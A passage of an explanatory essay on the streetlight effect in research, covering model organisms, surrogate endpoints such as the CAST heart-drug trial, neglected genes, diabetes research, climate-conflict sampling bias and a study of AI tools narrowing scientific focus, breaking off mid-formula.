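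He replies that scientists, unlike drunks, build technology. To find keys in a dark park they may need night-vision goggles, and they should build them under the streetlight, because anyone who tries to assemble goggles in the dark will drop the screws and break the lenses. This argument accounts for torches and skill, which the search rule left out. It is also the only one of these defences that works when there is no chance of finding the keys under the lamp, since the goggle-maker isn't looking for them there.

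The author himself raises the main difficulty, which is that goggles tested only in the light may well fail in the park. He expects the first pair to need more work, but thinks the builders will by then know enough about making goggles to adjust them in the dark. That is plausible for a technique that people do take to the park. But a researcher who never leaves the lamp can make the same argument, because she can always say that the goggles aren't ready. The argument is credible when she can name the hard case her method is for and say what result would persuade her to try it there. The author doesn't claim that this defence always holds, and he grants that scientists sometimes fool themselves into solving an easy problem when they need to solve a hard one.

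### Mice, flies and bees

Biologists test these arguments whenever they use a model organism, a species they study partly to learn about others. Fruit flies are cheap and produce a new generation in about two weeks. Early in the twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University used them to work out that genes lie in order along chromosomes. This is also true in humans, so people who wanted to understand human heredity had good reason to study flies first.

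But the search rule can't justify this by itself, because it assumes that the searcher will recognise the target. A man who finds keys under the lamp can try them in his door. The mouse is only a proxy, since a drug that cures mice may not cure people.

A defender of testing drugs in mice needs to establish that drugs that work in people are more likely to work in mice than drugs that don't. Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs, of which 10 would work in people. If 8 of those 10 also work in mice, along with 18 of the 90 useless ones, then 26 drugs pass the mouse test and 8 of them, or 31 percent, are good. The company has lost two useful drugs but can run 26 human trials instead of 100. Now suppose that mice respond to half of the useful drugs and half of the useless ones. Fifty drugs pass and five of them are good, so the success rate is 10 percent, the same as without the test, even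 though the mice are just as convenient as in the first case.

To find out which case it is in, the company needs results for drugs that researchers have tried in both mice and people. Somebody therefore has to test at least a few drugs in people to learn whether the mouse results are useful. Their usefulness also depends on the question. A reader commenting on the 4gravitons essay makes the equivalent point about physics, that physicists can use a universe with the wrong curvature to answer questions that don't depend on its overall shape, but not questions about the cosmos as a whole. Flies were a good guide to chromosomes because they share the relevant machinery with people, but they have no antibodies, so they would be useless for testing a vaccine that works by producing antibodies.

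Bee research offers a real example of a scientist misled by convenient conditions, in this case by studying bees in a laboratory instead of a meadow. In a 2010 lecture, Chomsky cited research on bee communication as a model of good science because it used contrived experiments, far from natural conditions. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* accepts that scientists often need to simplify, but replies that Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, thought differently. Von Frisch recalled a distinguished scientist who had tested bees in his laboratory and concluded that they were colour-blind. Having seen how bees in the field reacted to bright flowers, von Frisch thought it more likely that the scientist was mistaken.

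Von Frisch went on to study bees closely in their natural surroundings, and his student Martin Lindauer recorded one bee's activities over the 25 days of its life. They also did experiments. According to Language Log, researchers of the period watched bees in settings from completely natural to fully artificial, and were held back mainly by a shortage of data. Von Frisch had concluded that a bee returning to the hive performs a dance that directs others to food, but biologists had no measurements of how accurately the others turned the dance into flight. In 2005 J. R. Riley and colleagues reported the flight paths of only 17 bees, which they had tracked by gluing small radar transponders to them.

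## Why researchers stay with what is easy to measure

A searcher who followed the search rule would leave the lamp after a few failures, but researchers can spend decades searching where measurement is easy. Some of their reasons are psychological, and others come from how scientists win grants and jobs. Economists have also shown that a group can get stuck under the lamp even when every member is perfectly rational.

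### Answering an easier question

When people face a hard question, they often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. Kahneman and Frederick (2002) call this attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited*. A manager who has to judge whether an applicant will still be doing good work in two years may instead judge how well he spoke in the interview, because that comes to mind at once. Unlike the drunk in the joke, who knows his keys are somewhere else, the manager thinks she has answered the original question.

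Expertise gives only limited protection against such errors. Kahneman and Frederick trace their field back to a 1969 survey of 84 people at two psychology meetings, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. Respondents judged how far they would trust particular statistical estimates and whether particular results would hold up in a repeat study. They put too much faith in small samples and took little account of sample size, although most of them could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation.

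If a study barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, a repeat with the same number of subjects has only about an even chance of reaching it again, even if the true effect is exactly as large as the study found. Someone who finds this surprising has probably judged how convincing the first result looked, which is much easier than estimating how often it would recur.

Unlike a survey answer, though, a research project takes years, so colleagues and reviewers have time to point out the mistake. Kahneman and Frederick reply in effect that the mistake persists anyway, because researchers commonly choose samples too small to test their hypotheses fairly. But small samples are also cheaper, so a researcher who uses one may understand the problem and lack the money to fix it.

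Organisations can make the easier question part of everyone's daily work. *Surrogation* is the habit of treating a measure as though it were the thing it stands for. If an airline uses a survey score to track passenger satisfaction, a manager who surrogates sees the score rise and sincerely believes she has made passengers happier. This differs from knowingly inflating the score to collect a bonus, for example by surveying only passengers whose flights landed on time.

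In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the habit of treating a measure as if it were the strategy it stands for. Managers did surrogate, but less when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic aim. In their follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, people who had helped select the strategy were less likely to surrogate. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause the habit, even without pay tied to it. Its results supported the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. A firm that stopped paying bonuses for the score would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

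These experiments were about managers, and although scientists work under similar conditions, applying the results to them is a guess. A psychologist who studies depression may inherit a questionnaire from her field, publish every result in questionnaire points and come to think of a fall in points as recovery. If the finding about selecting a strategy carries over to scientists, she is more likely to make this mistake than the colleagues who designed the questionnaire, because they had to argue about what it left out.

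### Problems a laboratory can finish

The need to earn a living can influence what scientists study, even if they never confuse the measure with the target. The sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988) studied how American cancer researchers came to favour one approach to the disease in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*. She interviewed scientists, technicians, students and administrators, observed university and company laboratories, and took part in courses on tumour biology.

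Fujimura calls a problem "doable" if a laboratory can turn it into a successful project. Scientists have to bring together money, space, staff, skills, materials and an audience that wants the results. They also have to do it quickly, because universities judge them by their publications and students. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that "the whole structure of science is pushing for quick results" and that funders would reject anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years.

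The approach that won combined the oncogene theory with recombinant DNA methods. According to the theory, cancer begins when certain normal genes in a cell turn into cancer-causing ones. The methods let researchers test this by cutting, copying and reading genes. These methods were difficult at first. For example, separating pieces of DNA by size took "golden hands" and a centrifuge until companies sold equipment that made it routine. By 1982 a laboratory could buy a manual of recipes. One oncogene group received so many requests for its probes (pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene) that a technician worked full-time to supply them. The group eventually gave its stocks to a non-profit collection, which sent them to anyone who paid for maintenance and shipping.

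Supporters of the theory also proposed questions that mattered to an important audience and that other laboratories could answer with equipment they had or could easily get. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million. By 1987 it was supporting 648, worth $103.2 million. The category was new in 1983, so some of the growth may be older work relabelled. But NIH support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Fujimura concluded that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because so many others had joined.

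This is good evidence that ease directs effort, the first condition for a streetlight effect, but much weaker evidence that the effort went to the wrong place. Researchers also had scientific reasons to switch, such as the chance to study human cancer after their own work had reached a dead end. Oncogenes turned out to matter in human cancer, and several drugs now act on the proteins they encode. Fujimura was explaining how the approach spread and didn't try to measure what other research would have found with the same money.

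In *Streetlight Effects*, a chapter on medical research, Khurana (2023) says that scientists embrace convenient data and substitute measures because they are low-risk, although this can slow medical progress in the long run. The risk is low for the researcher because she gets her paper whether or not the work advances medicine. Most of the harm falls on people who would have benefited from a discovery she didn't make.

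### How rational people get stuck

Johannes Hoelzemann and three other economists modeled this difference between private and public benefit mathematically in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, a working paper revised in June 2025 that has not been peer reviewed. Their model assumes that nobody is lazy, biased or confused.

The paper's numerical example has five people and five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 or 15 with probability 0.2. Everyone knows these odds, but at the start nobody knows what any particular project is worth. In each of two rounds, people choose a project one after another and can see what earlier people chose. At the end of the first round, everyone learns the value of every project that someone tried. Each person keeps the total from her two choices, and people who choose the same project all receive its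 full value.

An unknown project is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 on average. With no information, the five people spread out and try one project each, because this costs them nothing and gives them the most to choose from in the second round. The chance that at least one of the five projects is a 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The chance that the best is a 6 is 0.8⁵ − 0.7⁵, or about 16 percent. Each person therefore expects

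3.6 + (0.672 × 15 + 0.160 × 6) ≈ 14.6.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is a 6. Anyone can take it twice and be sure of 12. Someone who explores alone gets 3.6 on average in the first round. In the second, she takes a 15 if she found one and otherwise goes back to the 6, for an average of 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. Her total is 11.4, so she does better by taking the 6 twice. The same is true for everyone else, so they all take the 6 and nobody finds a 15.

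The lone explorer would lose only 0.6, and the other four would gain a lot. If she found a 15, the other four could move to it in the second round after giving up nothing in the first. The table shows what people would expect to get if some of them explored, each trying a different unknown project.

| Number who explore | Each explorer gets | Each person who stays gets | Group total | Chance of finding a 15 |
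|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0 | 60.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 20% |
| 2 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 71.4 | 36% |
| 3 | 14.0 | 16.4 | 74.8 | 49% |
| 4 | 14.9 | 17.3 | 77.0 | 59% |

If four people explored, even the explorers would be better off than when everyone takes the 6. But any one of them could raise her payoff from 14.9 to 16.4 by staying with the 6 while the other three explore. The others have the same incentive, so the arrangement breaks down.

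The information is harmful only because the group can't make a binding agreement. With no information, the group expects about 73 in total. If it knew about the 6 and could require four people to explore, it would expect 77. A funder could also persuade one person to explore by paying them slightly more than 0.6, and the other four would gain 7.2 between them.

The effect depends on fairly particular numbers. A lone explorer gives up 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 in the first round and gains 0.2 × (15 − 6) = 1.8 on average in the second. If the best project were worth more than 16.5, the gain would exceed the loss and someone would explore. If it were worth less than about 12, the group would do better with the information than without it. The model shows that accurate information can make rational people worse off, but not that this is common.

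Adding a third round would also give someone enough reason to explore. A 15 found in the first round could then be used in both later rounds, so a lone explorer would give up 2.4 and expect to gain 3.6. People who have to show results soon have less reason to explore, which fits the virologist's remark that funders want progress within five years.

### Looking for diamonds

The economists tested the model online in December 2024 with 180 people, mostly students, from the participant pool of an economics laboratory in Vienna. Each person played 20 games in groups of five, for a total of 720 group games. Five mountains represented the projects, and each hid a topaz (60 percent chance), a ruby (20 percent) or a diamond (20 percent). In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11.

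The main test used 480 of these games, played by 120 of the people, in which everyone who chose a mountain received the full value of its gem. In some games the economists revealed one gem at the start. Revealing a ruby cut the group's payoff by about 5 percent compared with no information, and reduced the share of unknown mountains that people explored by 38.6 percentage points. When there was a diamond, groups with no information always found it, and revealing a ruby lowered that success rate by about 56 percent. Revealing a topaz made no clear difference, and revealing a diamond raised payoffs a lot.

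Groups that saw a ruby earned about 4.8 euros more than uninformed groups in the first period and about 8.0 euros less in the second. The early gain helps explain why they acted on the information.

But they did not act on it as uniformly as the model predicts. With the gem values in the experiment, rational players who care only about their average earnings should never leave a revealed ruby. Yet these groups explored 45 percent of the unknown mountains and found the diamond in 45.5 percent of the games that had one. The economists also measured each person's dislike of risk in a separate task, and more cautious people were less likely to leave the ruby. A very cautious person would take the ruby even when playing alone, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how people behave than of their reasons.

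Exploring is also easier in the game than in science, because every player knew that diamonds existed, what they were worth and how common they were. A biologist with a moderately promising gene doesn't know whether a better one exists, so staying with the first gene is more reasonable. This uncertainty also complicates one of the paper's recommendations, to delay releasing intermediate results unless there is strong evidence that a project is a high-value lead. The people who hold the results usually can't tell whether their finding is only intermediate until someone has looked for a better one.

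The other 240 games tested rivalry, in which a gem loses its value once enough people have chosen it. When only the first three people to choose a mountain received anything, a revealed ruby no longer affected payoffs, but it still cut exploration by about 20 points and discovery by about 24, though the discovery figure is uncertain. When only the first person received anything, the ruby had no effect on either. This was almost inevitable, because five people who can't share a mountain have to spread out over all five mountains.

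Scientific credit falls between these cases. The economists cite research in which follow-up projects received about 79 percent as many citations as similar projects that finished first. If finishing second brings nearly as much credit, competition gives scientists only a weak reason to move away from a known lead. More competition might help, but the economists also cite evidence that scientists who race each other do poorer work.

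### Early leads on disease genes

The economists' third test uses real research. A scientist looking for the genetic cause of a disease can choose from more than 19,000 genes, and other people's published results give her a few places to start. The paper's two opening cases show how a good start might do harm.

People with Tangier disease have extremely low blood levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between the disease and the gene APOA1, and researchers followed it up. The real cause was mutations in another gene, ABCA1, which scientists did not identify until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, which produces growths in the colon, found only weak leads, so scientists looked more widely. They found the responsible gene, APC, in 1991, eight years before ABCA1, although the two diseases had attracted similar numbers of papers.

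Any two diseases differ in many ways, and one of these genes may simply have been harder to find. The economists therefore turned to DisGeNET, a database of published links between genes and diseases, and followed thousands of diseases from 1980 to 2019. DisGeNET gives each link a score between 0 and 1 for the strength of the evidence. The economists called a link low-value if its score was below the 60th percentile, medium-value between the 60th and 90th, and high-value above that. A high-value link counted as a breakthrough. They then compared diseases whose best gene before 2000 was medium-value with diseases whose best gene was low-value. (Tangier disease and Gardner syndrome both had a breakthrough before 2000, so neither one belongs to either group.)

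The 16-point drop in breakthroughs mentioned earlier comes from the paper's abstract, and the introduction adds an average delay of 2.8 years. The main analysis finds a smaller drop of 10.5 points and a shorter delay of 1.7 years. It uses 4,760 of the 5,519 diseases that the data section lists as having at least 10 papers. The larger figures come only from a check that leaves out diseases with 25 papers or fewer. The introduction's count of 3,864 diseases probably comes from that check too, but the paper doesn't explain it.

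| Diseases included | Number in the analysis | Change in chance of a breakthrough | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 papers | 5,641 | −4.3 points (not statistically significant) | 0.9 years |
| At least 10 papers (main analysis) | 4,760 | −10.5 points | 1.7 years |
| More than 15 papers | 4,149 | −12.1 points | 2.1 years |
| More than 25 papers | 3,355 | −16.2 points | 2.8 years |

The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size depends heavily on which diseases the economists include. It shrinks to about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, if they end the early period in 1995 or count only the top 5 percent of scores as breakthroughs. The best single estimate is 10.5 points, but it is uncertain.

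The economists also report that the effect disappears where many scientists compete, but their figures, though consistent with the model's prediction about rivalry, hardly support it. Among the diseases with the fewest principal investigators (the scientists who lead laboratories), a medium-value early gene lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points. Among those with the most, the estimate was 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way, so it is compatible with no effect or a very large one. The delays in the two groups were also nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

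### What the mice can and can't settle

Diseases for which scientists find a medium-value gene early may also be unusual in some other way that makes a breakthrough less likely. To get round this problem, the economists used genes that have a close counterpart in mice, which makes them cheaper to study. By their estimate, these genes appeared in publications about 2.6 years earlier than others. For each disease, the economists calculated the share of its mouse-matched genes that were medium-value. Where this share is high, scientists who pick genes for convenience are more likely to come across a medium-value one first. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

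With this method, a medium-value early gene lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delayed it by 15.9 years. These figures don't confirm the earlier ones, because the comparison group now also includes diseases for which scientists had already made a breakthrough before 2000. Those diseases make up more than half of the sample, and they all have a breakthrough by definition, so any other group will compare poorly with them.

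The method also assumes that the share of medium-value mouse genes affects later breakthroughs only through what scientists happened to find early. This may not hold, because some diseases come from a fault in one gene, while many common ones come from small contributions by many genes. A disease of the second kind could easily have many medium-value genes, including mouse-matched ones, and no high-value gene. It would then show a high medium-value share and no breakthrough even if scientists had searched perfectly. The economists compare diseases within the same medical class, which removes some of these differences but probably not all.

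They also looked separately at diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, where there was definitely something to find. In that group, a medium-value early gene added about 0.7 years of delay, and the estimate was not statistically significant. Part of the delay in the full sample may therefore come from diseases that have no high-value gene. But excluding diseases still waiting in 2019 removes the longest delays, so this check probably understates the harm.

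The evidence score has a streetlight problem of its own. It is the sum of four parts:

- up to 0.6 for support from expert-curated databases
- 0.2 for evidence from mice or rats
- 0.1 for support from more than one of a set of genetic databases
- 0.01 for each paper, up to a maximum of 0.1

Suppose two genes matter equally to a disease, and each appears in one curated database. Scientists have tested the first gene's mouse counterpart, and ten papers mention the gene, so it scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The second has no mouse evidence and three papers, so it scores 0.3 + 0.03 = 0.33. The economists use this score as a proxy for the value of a link, but it measures how well scientists have documented the link, so an important gene that nobody has studied can't count as a breakthrough.

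The economists defend the score by showing that high-scoring links have more clinical citations, patents and approved drugs. This evidence is useful, but drug companies read the same papers and may favour well-documented genes for the same reasons as everyone else. The economists also found that the ranking of links changed little between 2015 and 2020. But their early period ended in 2000, and a gene that looks middling in hindsight may have looked excellent to the people working on it then. When the economists repeated the main analysis with the 2015 scores, the effect on breakthroughs fell to 4.9 points and was only marginally significant.

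The paper has firmer evidence that research narrows after an early success. When scientists found a first medium-value gene for a disease, the number of new genes they tried per paper fell by about 24 percent of its average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. A similar fall appeared among diseases closely related to one that already had a breakthrough, where scientists had more reason to expect a better gene. Some of the fall may come from follow-up papers on the promising gene, which lower the ratio even if scientists try as many new genes as before. The economists adjust for the number of papers each year, which should correct for part of this effect.

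Narrowing could still make sense if work on a medium-value gene led to discoveries elsewhere, such as the cause of a related disease. The economists found that this seldom happened. A gene with a medium-value link to a related disease was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to be a breakthrough for the disease in question than a gene with no recorded link to any related disease. For a gene that was already a breakthrough in a related disease, the difference was 23 points.

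## Cases in medicine, biology and social science

The heart drugs that Freedman described in Discover are a clear case of measuring the wrong thing, because investigators later ran a trial that counted deaths. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which may then produce extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophy paper, explains why these worried doctors. An extra beat comes before the heart has filled, so it pumps too little blood, and it can set off ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering that is usually fatal without treatment. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats should therefore have saved lives.

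Extra beats were also easy to count. A portable monitor can record them in a day, whereas comparing death rates takes hundreds of patients and months. The extra beats were a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory or bodily measure that a trial uses in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as death.

### Fewer extra beats, more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, investigators gave heart-attack patients encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo to see whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced sudden death. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a medical review, reports on 1,498 patients, of whom 755 took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. All had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats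 an hour.

The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm (1.7 to 7.9). These ranges are wide, but even the low end for total deaths is a 60 percent increase. A second trial continued testing moricizine until 1992, when investigators stopped it because that drug also increased deaths.

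The drugs did suppress the extra beats. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, patients on the drugs had about as many rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart as patients on the placebo, but more of these events were fatal. The drugs seem to have left patients less able to survive a crisis, which nobody could have learned by counting beats. In general,

change in deaths = change through the surrogate + change by any other route.

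Suppose extra heartbeats kill 2 of every 100 patients in a year, and a drug stops the extra beats but kills 5 of every 100 in some other way. Deaths rise by 3 per 100 patients, but a doctor who looks only at the heart monitor would judge the drug a complete success.

Doctors had treated a measure that was easy to take as if it showed whether patients would live. It is harder to judge whether they should have known it was a poor guide, because they had a plausible mechanism linking it to survival. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. That gave doctors good reason to count deaths before relying on heartbeat measurements, so the case meets the conditions for a streetlight effect.

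Ease of measurement may not be the whole explanation. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also discusses Holman's argument that this was a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence. The two explanations are compatible. A company whose drug suppresses extra heartbeats has an incentive to promote them as a measure, and doctors are more likely to accept a measure they can easily take themselves.

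According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later applied the trial's result too broadly. The trial had covered only people who had survived a heart attack, but doctors extended its result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. This was more defensible than the original mistake. If a drug has killed one group of heart patients and other treatments exist, it is reasonable to be cautious about giving it to similar patients.

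### How medicine checks a surrogate

Medicine did not give up surrogates after the trial, because waiting for deaths can delay a useful drug by years. Statisticians instead worked out what a surrogate has to do before anyone should trust it. Ross Prentice published the strictest standard in 1989, the same year that investigators halted encainide and flecainide. Under his criteria, the treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The last of these requirements is

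P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment the patient received. It means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment she received adds nothing to the prediction of whether she will live. Extra beats fail badly. The patients on the drugs had fewer of them and died more often, so anyone who predicted the drugs' effect from the beats would have got its direction wrong.

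A single trial can rarely show that a surrogate meets this standard, since a small trial may miss a treatment's other effects. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another with different side effects. Researchers therefore compare many trials to check whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The table uses invented figures.

| Trial | Improvement in surrogate | Fall in deaths if the surrogate is good | Fall in deaths if it is poor |
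|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| B | 20% | 10% | −3% (deaths rise) |
| C | 30% | 15% | 4% |

If a new drug improves the good surrogate by 24 percent, a researcher can expect deaths to fall by about 12 percent. She can't predict the effect on deaths from an improvement in the poor surrogate, even if patients with better readings lived longer within every trial, because those patients may have been healthier to begin with.

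As with the mouse tests, somebody first has to do the slow work of running enough trials that count deaths. The prediction is also less reliable for a drug that works differently from those in the earlier trials.

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has proved a reliable surrogate. Drug combinations that keep the virus at very low levels also prevent AIDS and death, and regulators now approve new HIV drugs largely on this measure. The virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so most of their benefit comes from lowering viral load. Viral load cannot show whether a drug damages the kidneys, so trials have to record side effects separately.

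### The genes that nobody studies

The economists' estimate from gene-disease data concerned what happens after an early lead. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) asked why some human genes attract scientists' attention at all. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene and trained a statistical model to predict how many papers scientists had published on it. They tested the model only on genes left out of the training.

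For the 12,948 genes with complete data, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions from only 15 of the features had a correlation of 0.61. These features include how much of a gene's RNA or protein cells produce, how long the gene is, whether its protein is electrically charged or repels water, and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

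Some of these features also suggest that a gene is important. For instance, if very few people carry a mutation that disables a gene, the body probably needs that gene. So the model's success alone doesn't show that scientists chose genes for convenience.

The history of the field is better evidence. Genes that scientists had reported by 1991 make up 16 percent of all genes but account for 49 percent of the literature of 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on matching genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. They also looked at two signs of a gene's importance, sensitivity to damaging mutations and links to human traits in genetic surveys. Compared with the least studied genes, the most studied were three to five times as likely to show these signs but received 13 times as much attention. Genes that were easier to study were therefore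 more likely to be important, but not by enough to justify how much more attention they received.

Attempts to broaden the search have had little success. With rare exceptions, the Human Genome Project did not lead scientists to explore new genes. The National Institutes of Health offers exploratory grants that don't require preliminary data, which might make obscure genes easier to study, but 5 percent of genes still accounted for half of the publications from the research these grants supported. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at the current rate, scientists would need at least five more decades to study every gene sufficiently.

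Lack of data is no longer the main obstacle to studying neglected genes. No full paper had focused on 27 percent of the genes, but for 83 percent of these, existing data could already guide an experiment. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a later study, found that genome-wide experiments often turn up little-studied genes, but that researchers drop them when they summarise and write up the results. More genome-wide data will not help much if this continues. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports the same neglect early in the pandemic, although it was not yet clear how important the ignored genes were.

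One formerly ignored gene, C1orf106, has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. Researchers later found that it helps keep the junctions between cells stable. Few biologists would claim that genes like this do nothing, so they mostly don't draw the overstated conclusion that the stricter definition of the streetlight effect requires, and the problem is better described as neglect.

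### Diabetes in mice and in people

Researchers studying type 1 diabetes have both looked in the wrong place and measured the wrong thing. In this disease, the immune system destroys beta cells, which make insulin and sit in pancreatic clusters called islets. *Insulitis in human type 1 diabetes* explains that doctors have no readily available and ethical way to examine a living patient's pancreas in detail, so they have largely had to infer how the disease works. Much of what they believed came from the NOD mouse, a strain that develops diabetes spontaneously.

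*The Streetlight Effect in Type 1 Diabetes* (Battaglia and Atkinson, 2015) lists eight common beliefs that it attributes to the streetlight effect. The table compares four of them with later evidence, mostly from pancreas tissue.

| Belief | What researchers found in people |
|---|---|
| Nearly all patients have inflamed islets | Within a month of onset, 73% of patients aged 14 or under had them, but only 29% of those aged 15 to 40 |
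| Symptoms begin when 85–95% of beta cells are gone | About two-thirds of islets lack insulin at that point, with wide variation |
| The pancreas starts out normal | It is 20–50% smaller in patients and in people at high risk |
| Patients eventually lose all their beta cells | Most of the long-term patients studied still had some |

The clearest example of the streetlight effect is the belief that people do not get diabetes without inflamed pancreatic islets. Researchers assumed this because it is true of NOD mice. But in a 1965 study of human tissue, nearly a third of the patients had no such inflammation, so evidence against the belief had been in print for fifty years.

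The evidence against the other beliefs is less decisive. An islet without insulin is not quite the same as a lost beta cell, so the second row compares two different measures. The people at high risk in the third row already had antibodies against their own tissue, and Battaglia and Atkinson accept that nobody knows whether the pancreas is small from birth. They also concede that others might attribute some of these beliefs to status quo bias or a bandwagon effect. This seems right for the belief that type 1 and type 2 diabetes are separate diseases, because that belief has little to do with what is easy to study. Atkinson co-wrote some of the pancreas research that the article recommends, and he and Battaglia admit they may have biases of their own.

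Later tissue studies supported part of what researchers had learned from mice. Battaglia and Atkinson complained that the field concentrated too much on T cells, a type of immune cell. According to *The Immunology of type 1 diabetes*, donated tissue shows that T cells gather in human islets, and a drug that suppresses T cells helped preserve beta cells in trials about forty years ago. But *The extra-islet pancreas supports autoimmunity in human type 1 diabetes*, which included tissue from only eight patients, also found changes in the mix of cells outside the islets, where Battaglia and Atkinson had said researchers should look.

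Tissue banks have coverage problems too. The American bank that supplied those eight had nearly 200 cases of type 1 diabetes, but only 17 had documented inflammation of the islets. Many donors die years after the disease begins, so the low count does not show that inflammation is rare at onset. *From pancreas and islet resources to diabetes insights* describes a British collection with the opposite bias. Of its 171 donors with type 1 diabetes, 119 had had the disease for less than a year, and the collection is designed to favour people who developed it young. It is well suited to studying how the disease begins in children, but less informative about adults.

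### Studying climate where there is a war

Social scientists also have to choose where to look. In a 2018 letter to Nature Climate Change, four researchers searched for papers published between 1990 and 2017 on whether climate change causes violent conflict, and counted the places each one discussed. Africa had the most mentions, with 77. Asia had 54 in the letter's table but 45 in its text. Kenya and Sudan were the most studied countries.

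Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths since 1989 received almost three times as many mentions as others, after the researchers adjusted for several other characteristics. Climate risk had no such effect. Of the 20 countries ranked highest for exposure to climate change or for climate risk (ten from each ranking), none was among the ten most studied, and 11 did not appear in the literature at all. For example, many scholars have studied how drought affected Syria before its civil war, but few have studied Jordan or Lebanon, which had the same drought and no large-scale violence.

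A researcher who picks Syria because it had a war is choosing cases by their outcome, which is selection bias but not necessarily a streetlight effect. The letter has separate, weaker evidence that researchers choose places that are easy to study. Former British colonies received more mentions, possibly because they have better historical records such as weather data, and until recently only Africa had large databases of where conflicts took place. But the letter's explanation for the colonial pattern is an inference, and its search covered mostly English-language journals, which probably give more space to former British colonies anyway.

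The letter concluded that the literature exaggerates the link between climate and conflict. Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepted that there was some bias but replied that this conclusion begs the question, because better-chosen cases might show a stronger link. A simple example supports him by showing that studying only wars can exaggerate a link or hide one. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have a drought, and one in ten countries goes to war, with or without a drought. Eight of the ten wars then follow a drought, so someone who studies only the wars might wrongly conclude that drought causes war. Now suppose that 20 countries have a drought and 4 of them go to war, as do 8 of the other 80. Drought doubles the risk, but only 4 of the 12 wars follow one, so the same researcher might wrongly dismiss drought as a cause.

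Levy also pointed to two of the papers that the letter cited. One found no effect of climate on land conflicts in Mali, which the researchers had chosen because an effect was likely there. The other compared two parts of the Middle East under similar climate stress and concluded that people had exaggerated the role of climate. Careful researchers can therefore study a violent place and still find no link, but two papers are not enough to show that the literature as a whole is balanced. The four researchers who wrote the letter, Ide, Barnett and colleagues (2018), answered Levy in the same issue with *Reply to ‘Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate–conflict claims’*.

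Levy is right that biased selection alone is no reason to lower an estimate of the link. But it should make people less certain of it, and studying more peaceful countries would help in either case. The letter notes that large statistical studies already include many peaceful cases, although from only a few regions, so its criticism applies mainly to studies of one or a few countries.

### AI tools and the range of science

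AI tools learn from data, so they could draw scientists towards topics where data are plentiful. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in Nature in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75 percent. They counted older statistical methods as AI, so most of the evidence predates chatbots. The results for papers published since 2023 were consistent with the rest, but that period is still short.

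To compare the range of topics, they used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers. These work like coordinates on a map, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

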